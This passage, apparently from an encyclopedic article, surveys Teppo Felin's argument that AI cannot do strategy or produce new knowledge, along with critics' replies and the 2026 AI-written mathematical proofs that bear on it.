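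The strongest objection came from Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, in the exchange that Chater and colleagues published. They said that economists' standard of rationality requires only that a person's preferences be consistent, not that she see the whole world. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea, tea to milk, and milk to coffee. A trader can swap her coffee for milk, the milk for tea, and the tea for coffee, charging a small fee each time, until she has no money left. This shows that she is irrational by her own standards, without requiring a list of every use of coffee.

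Felin, Koenderink and Krueger replied with an example about markets. Economists joke that there are no $500 bills on the sidewalk, because someone would already have picked them up. The joke assumes that opportunities are as easy to recognize as money. Most aren't, and a price can't reflect a use that nobody has thought of. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks markets leave nothing to discover, but it doesn't address the example of the woman with the coffee. Chater and Oaksford's point about consistent preferences still stands, and so does the claim that people can't work out what a screwdriver might be for just by being consistent.

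Felin and Kauffman returned to the subject in "Disruptive evolution" (2023). They use "functional excess" to mean that things can do more than they were made or selected to do. People find some of these extra uses by experimenting, and science is one of their tools.

### Law, big data and machines

Felin's first writing on computers and judgment grew out of this research. In "The law and big data" (2018), he, Kauffman, Koppl and the legal scholar Caryn Devins criticized proposals to use large datasets to make legal decisions or to tailor rules to individuals. Software might, for instance, set each driver's speed limit based on her record. They argued that both laws and data need interpretation, and that their meanings keep changing in ways no one can foresee from past cases. They also feared that courts relying on the same data would repeat one another's mistakes, and that the law would lose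 the local differences that help it adapt.

They accepted that big data has legitimate uses in law. Their argument is strongest when a court faces something new, such as the first dispute over a kind of property that didn't exist when the legislature wrote the statute, and weaker for routine decisions. Human judges can't list the future uses of a law either, so software's inability to do so isn't by itself a reason to prefer the judge.

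In the *Aeon* essay, Felin argued that the belief in human blindness was feeding excitement about replacing people's judgment with computers, which don't get bored or distracted. As Freethought Blogs' *what is obvious is not always that obvious* (2018) recounts, he denied that computers are immune to the fallacy of obviousness. A computer could count the passes perfectly and also report the gorilla, the floor and every player's hair color without identifying which of these matters. In his view, processing more data faster doesn't solve that problem, and nobody can program a computer to ask new questions.

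Later that month he discussed the same research and what it meant for entrepreneurship and innovation with the economist Russ Roberts, on the EconTalk podcast episode *Teppo Felin on Blindness, Rationality, and Perception* (2018). The gorilla film can't show whether a machine could ask a new question, because the experimenters supplied the question in it too.

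## Writing on AI, with Matthias Holweg and others

Felin first presented his argument about AI at the October 2023 conference in Milan on the theory-based view. He wrote the paper, *Theory Is All You Need*, with Matthias Holweg. Its first draft had the subtitle "AI, Human Cognition, and Decision Making", but by the time *Strategy Science* published it in December 2024, "Causal Reasoning" had replaced "Decision Making". The title plays on "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind large language models (LLMs). LLMs are AI systems that first learn to predict the next piece of text from a vast body of writing.

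Between the draft and the published paper, Felin returned to Russ Roberts's podcast. The summary of EconTalk's *When Prediction Is Not Enough (with Teppo Felin)* (2024) illustrates the thesis with the claim that the Wright brothers would almost certainly never have left the ground if they had let AI guide their decisions. His papers with Mari Sako and Jessica Hullman followed in 2025.

### "Theory Is All You Need"

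The paper answers scholars who expected AI to take over human decisions. Daniel Kahneman wrote in 2018 that "you should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible". The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argued in *Prediction Machines* that prediction is central to decisions under uncertainty, and AI is good at prediction. Felipe Csaszar and two colleagues thought that the text used to train LLMs already contained much of what a strategist needs to know about customers, competitors and strategy itself. Their paper appeared in the same issue of *Strategy Science*, just before the reply.

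Felin and Holweg begin by comparing how a model and a child learn language. They estimate that the latest LLMs in early 2024 were trained on about 13 trillion tokens, each roughly a word. A child hears some 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million in five years, so the model gets about 356,000 times as much. The model's text is also cleaner, because editors have corrected much of it, while the child hears repetition and unfinished sentences. They conclude that the child's mind must add something of its own, as Felin and Foss had once argued about firms and experience.

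The figures show that LLMs need far more text than children, even allowing for what a child learns by looking and touching. But a model that needs more text to learn may still produce new ideas once it has been trained.

Felin and Holweg did not believe that LLMs could produce new knowledge, except for "random flukes that might emerge due to their stochastic nature", meaning lucky accidents that arise because an LLM chooses each word partly by chance. They described an LLM as a machine for putting the same thing in different words. In their view, it could write endless Wikipedia-style articles on a subject, but a specialist would learn nothing from them.

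To explain why, they imagine an LLM in 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, trained on everything written by then. Most of those texts put the earth at the center of the universe, and Ptolemy's calculations, which assumed this, predicted the planets' movements well. If asked about Galileo's claim that the earth circles the sun, the model would repeat the majority view and label his claim delusional. It would be more likely to endorse the astrology of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, which many educated people took seriously.

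Hunter (2024), in *A Review of "Theory Is All You Need" by Felin and Holwig*, responded to the draft by arguing that an LLM's answers depend on the role it is given. When he asked Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, whether a table is conscious, it said no. When he told it to act as a creative scientist who explains unexpected phenomena, it argued that a table might be conscious. A model can therefore depart from the consensus on request. This doesn't fully answer the thought experiment, because a contrarian model in 1633 could have defended many unfounded theories just as well as Galileo's.

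But people have the same difficulty. Felin and Holweg concede that it is hard to tell in advance which beliefs are delusions and which are ahead of their time. Most educated people in 1633 also sided against Galileo, so the thought experiment compares a model's typical answer with an exceptional man's best idea.

Galileo's position is an example of what Felin and Holweg call data–belief asymmetry. He held a belief that the evidence of his day did not support, and then looked for evidence that would. They think new knowledge depends on this, though psychologists usually treat it as a fault, under names such as confirmation bias. Felin and Holweg's main example is the Wright brothers.

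In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly, and concluded that people would never fly. Lord Kelvin declined to join an aeronautical society because he had "not the slightest molecule of faith" in human flight. The German aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a flying accident in 1896. Wilbur Wright nevertheless wrote that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible".

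He and his brother Orville turned this belief into three problems: lift, propulsion and steering. To study lift, they built a wind tunnel, tested wings of many shapes at different angles, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures were too high. They also watched birds. LeConte had looked at how much birds weigh, while the Wrights looked at how birds hold their wings in a turn. Each side used its theory to decide which facts about birds mattered.

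Felin and Holweg write that "no rational Bayesian should have believed in heavier-than-air flight", which is too strong. Lilienthal had made many successful glides before the one that killed him, so the evidence was mixed. Someone who gave the Wright brothers only a 1% chance could also have justified paying for their experiments. If a working airplane was worth $1 million, a 1% chance of one was worth $10,000, far more than a small wind tunnel cost.

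The Wrights' rivals also believed in flight, including Samuel Langley, whose machine failed in front of a crowd a few weeks before the brothers succeeded. The Wrights' advantage was how they broke the problem down and tested the parts. Hunter argued that an AI system could learn to do this too, because an experiment is a sequence of actions, much as a text is a sequence of words.

### A stronger claim

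In a footnote to the 2024 paper, Felin and Holweg limited their argument to past and current AI, and said that future systems might replicate the kinds of reasoning they considered unique to humans.

Felin and Sako kept some of this caution in their 2025 *Communications of the ACM* column, *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?* They named the human advantage "counter-to-data" reasoning and used Airbnb as their example. They also cited puzzles that LLMs struggled with. In one, the letters *b* and *u* trade places in the alphabet, and the task is to name the letter after *a*. People easily answer *u*. Felin and Sako wrote that harder problems could be out of AI's reach "at least for now", but also that people's ability to reason against the data and run experiments "cannot be automated". Failures on puzzles can support the first claim but not the second, because they can't show that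 no later system will do better.

The working paper with Hullman is about actor-specific decisions, which depend on one person's or firm's own beliefs and situation. In a talk at Bocconi, *AI and Actor-Specific Decisions*, Felin gave four criteria for recognizing them, with the acronym FIRE: forward-looking, individual, reasoning-intensive and experimental (someone has to act in the world to get the data). He proposed the criteria as a way to identify decisions that people should not hand over to AI.

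Suppose that 70% of restaurants that open a second branch lose money on it. An owner considering one may know that a hospital is being built across the street from her site and that her best cook wants to run the branch. The 70% comes mostly from restaurants with neither advantage. Felin's point is that she has to decide about her own branch, which no average describes. She should still worry about the figure, because the owners who lost money presumably had good reasons too. She could also tell an AI system about the hospital and the cook, so part of her advantage over it is only information it hasn't been given.

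In August 2025 the lab that Felin helps to run held a conference with *Strategy Science* on whether AI can do strategy. Seven panelists turned their remarks into essays, which were published together the following March as *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026). In his essay, "Why AI Cannot Do Strategy", Felin argued that AI is "by construction" backward-looking, that it learns from populations while strategy concerns single cases, and that it only recombines past patterns. He used the 1633 model again and wrote that the point "applies to science as it does to strategy". He no longer made the footnote's allowance for future systems, and if a limit comes from how AI is built, better versions of the same technology won't remove it.

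For the argument about recombination, Felin drew on a 2026 paper with M. Singell in the *European Economic Review*. Some scholars think LLMs find new ideas by combining old ones on a scale no person could match. Felin and Singell object that there are too many combinations. For example, 10,000 components make about 50 million pairs and 167 billion sets of three, and nearly all of them are useless. Something has to make a few stand out as worth trying, and they think a theory does this. This argument applies the fallacy of obviousness to ideas instead of things in a scene.

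### The evidence Felin cites

Felin cites Bonelli's study of venture capitalists to show that AI favors the past. In his summary, investors who adopted machine learning and predictive analytics backed start-ups that resembled earlier successes. They became better at predicting familiar outcomes, but were less likely to back the unusual companies that became rare, major successes. The column with Sako had cited a version of the study from February 2023, about three months after the release of ChatGPT, so the investors must have used mostly older software. The study is a good warning about tools that score companies by their similarity to past winners, but it is weak evidence about LLMs and can't show what AI is inherently unable to do.

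Felin also cites Gius, who studied competitions in which judges rate start-ups. According to Felin, disagreement among the judges was the best predictor of success. He infers that value lies where people disagree, and that systems trained to find common patterns will miss it. But Gius's result is itself a pattern across many start-ups, and Felin considers such patterns a poor guide to single cases. A program could also use the result by favoring start-ups that split the judges.

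Researchers at the University of Zurich have built something close to the imagined model of 1633. Each of their Ranke-4B models learns only from texts written before a cutoff date, which ranges from 1913 to 1946. Felin asks whether such a model can reason about new problems or the future, and answers that it can't, but he reports no test of this. The models are also small, with about four billion parameters, so a failure might be due to their size. A fairer test would give a much larger model the observations available at its cutoff and ask it for a theory that scientists worked out later.

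### Replies from the same debate

Csaszar answered the question with a conditional yes. He wrote that humans, too, learn only from past experience, and that an AI system doesn't have to think like a person to do well, just as airplanes fly without flapping their wings. Felin could reply that people run experiments, which create new data. But Csaszar also wants systems that design experiments, with LLMs as components.

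He sees a different obstacle, which is that strategy has nothing like the clear result of each game that lets a chess program improve. He therefore wants scholars to build tests, such as predicting how share prices will react to a firm's announcements. In his own 2024 study, experienced investors rated an LLM's business plans higher, on average, than plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up program. That is a modest result, because investors' opinions are a poor measure of whether a business will succeed, and investors turned down Airbnb, for example.

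Karim Lakhani, who had edited a special issue with Felin in 2017, objected to the idea of invention as a stroke of genius, pointing out that the Wrights built on thirty years of earlier research and failure. Felin and Holweg had described this themselves, including the brothers' request to the Smithsonian for records of past attempts. Both sides agree that the Wrights used earlier work but disagree over whether choosing among it took a theory.

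Lakhani also accepted that AI lacks causal reasoning, but said that executives rarely reason that way either. He thinks AI should be compared with fallible human experts. In an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, consultants with GPT-4 did 40% better on tasks within the model's abilities and 20% worse on tasks outside them. Given these results, choosing which tasks to use AI for matters more than deciding whether to use it at all.

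Felin's co-authors were more cautious than he was. Sako agreed that people must frame the problem, and contrasted strategy with an exam, where someone else has already chosen the questions. But she allowed that full automation might become possible, and asked whether anyone should want it. Hullman cited studies in which LLMs' ideas were less novel than people's, and concluded that AI was "unlikely to fully replace human strategists". Both based their views largely on what current systems do.

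Research by the sociologist James Evans gives Felin some support. Evans found that scientists who adopt AI tools receive more citations but study a narrower range of questions. However, he also reported that models trained to reason develop something like an internal debate, with more conflict on harder problems. This challenges Felin's earlier claim, written with Sako, that disagreement is "precisely what AI cannot capture well".

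Aaron Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when the essays appeared, though he wrote as a professor at Duke University. He thought AI was more likely to help strategists than to replace them. AI can already produce a market report, he wrote, but someone has to check it, persuade the chief executive and take responsibility if the plan fails. Most AI tools also lack enough information about the particular firm. These limits come from organizations and access to information, and some could shrink as the tools improve.

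In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to the special issue, Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026) leave open whether AI will advance in strategy through causal reasoning or by some other route, which they call an empirical question. They expect firms to hand tasks to AI where its performance can be measured, even if it doesn't reason about causes. Todd Zenger, Felin's closest collaborator, is one of the four authors, and their position is more open-minded than Felin's own.

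### Reasoning models and the proofs of 2026

Philosophers have also questioned the argument. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) point to models that write out intermediate steps, detect mistakes and try again. Developers can train such models on problems whose answers a program can check, rewarding successful attempts. Kempt and Lavie argue that imitating a person who thinks a problem through can be a form of reasoning, because it solves problems and produces new information. They add that most people don't reason like Aristotle or Newton most of the time.

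They misread Felin and Holweg's term "data–belief asymmetry" as the gap between AI and human reasoning. They accept that these models are brittle and lack common sense. But the training method they describe counts against the claim that AI is inherently backward-looking, because a model that learns from its own successes and failures learns from data that didn't exist before its attempts.

In "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding" (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

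In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers by similar formulas. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly even for large grids. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (November 2026), in "VP ≠ VNP", called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

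These proofs count against the 2024 claim that LLMs produce no new knowledge beyond random flukes. The models couldn't have copied the proofs from their training text, because nobody had found them, and a lucky string of words wouldn't pass a check of every step. Felin could call the proofs recombinations of known mathematics, but then recombination has produced knowledge that experts had sought for more than forty years. The footnote in the 2024 paper weakens this objection somewhat, because it limits the paper to the AI of its time. The 2026 essay has no such limit, since Felin said there that the constraint was built in and applied to science.

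The proofs neither refute nor confirm other parts of his argument. Mathematicians had posed both problems decades earlier, so the results don't show that AI can choose a problem worth solving, which Felin and Holweg had called a higher form of intelligence than solving one. The proofs also don't show AI holding a belief against the evidence, as the Wrights did, since most specialists already expected VP and VNP to differ. Mathematics also meets Csaszar's condition unusually well, because a computer can check the answer. In 2007 no computer could have checked whether strangers would pay to sleep in one another's homes, so Chesky and Gebbia had to put air mattresses on the floor and see who came.
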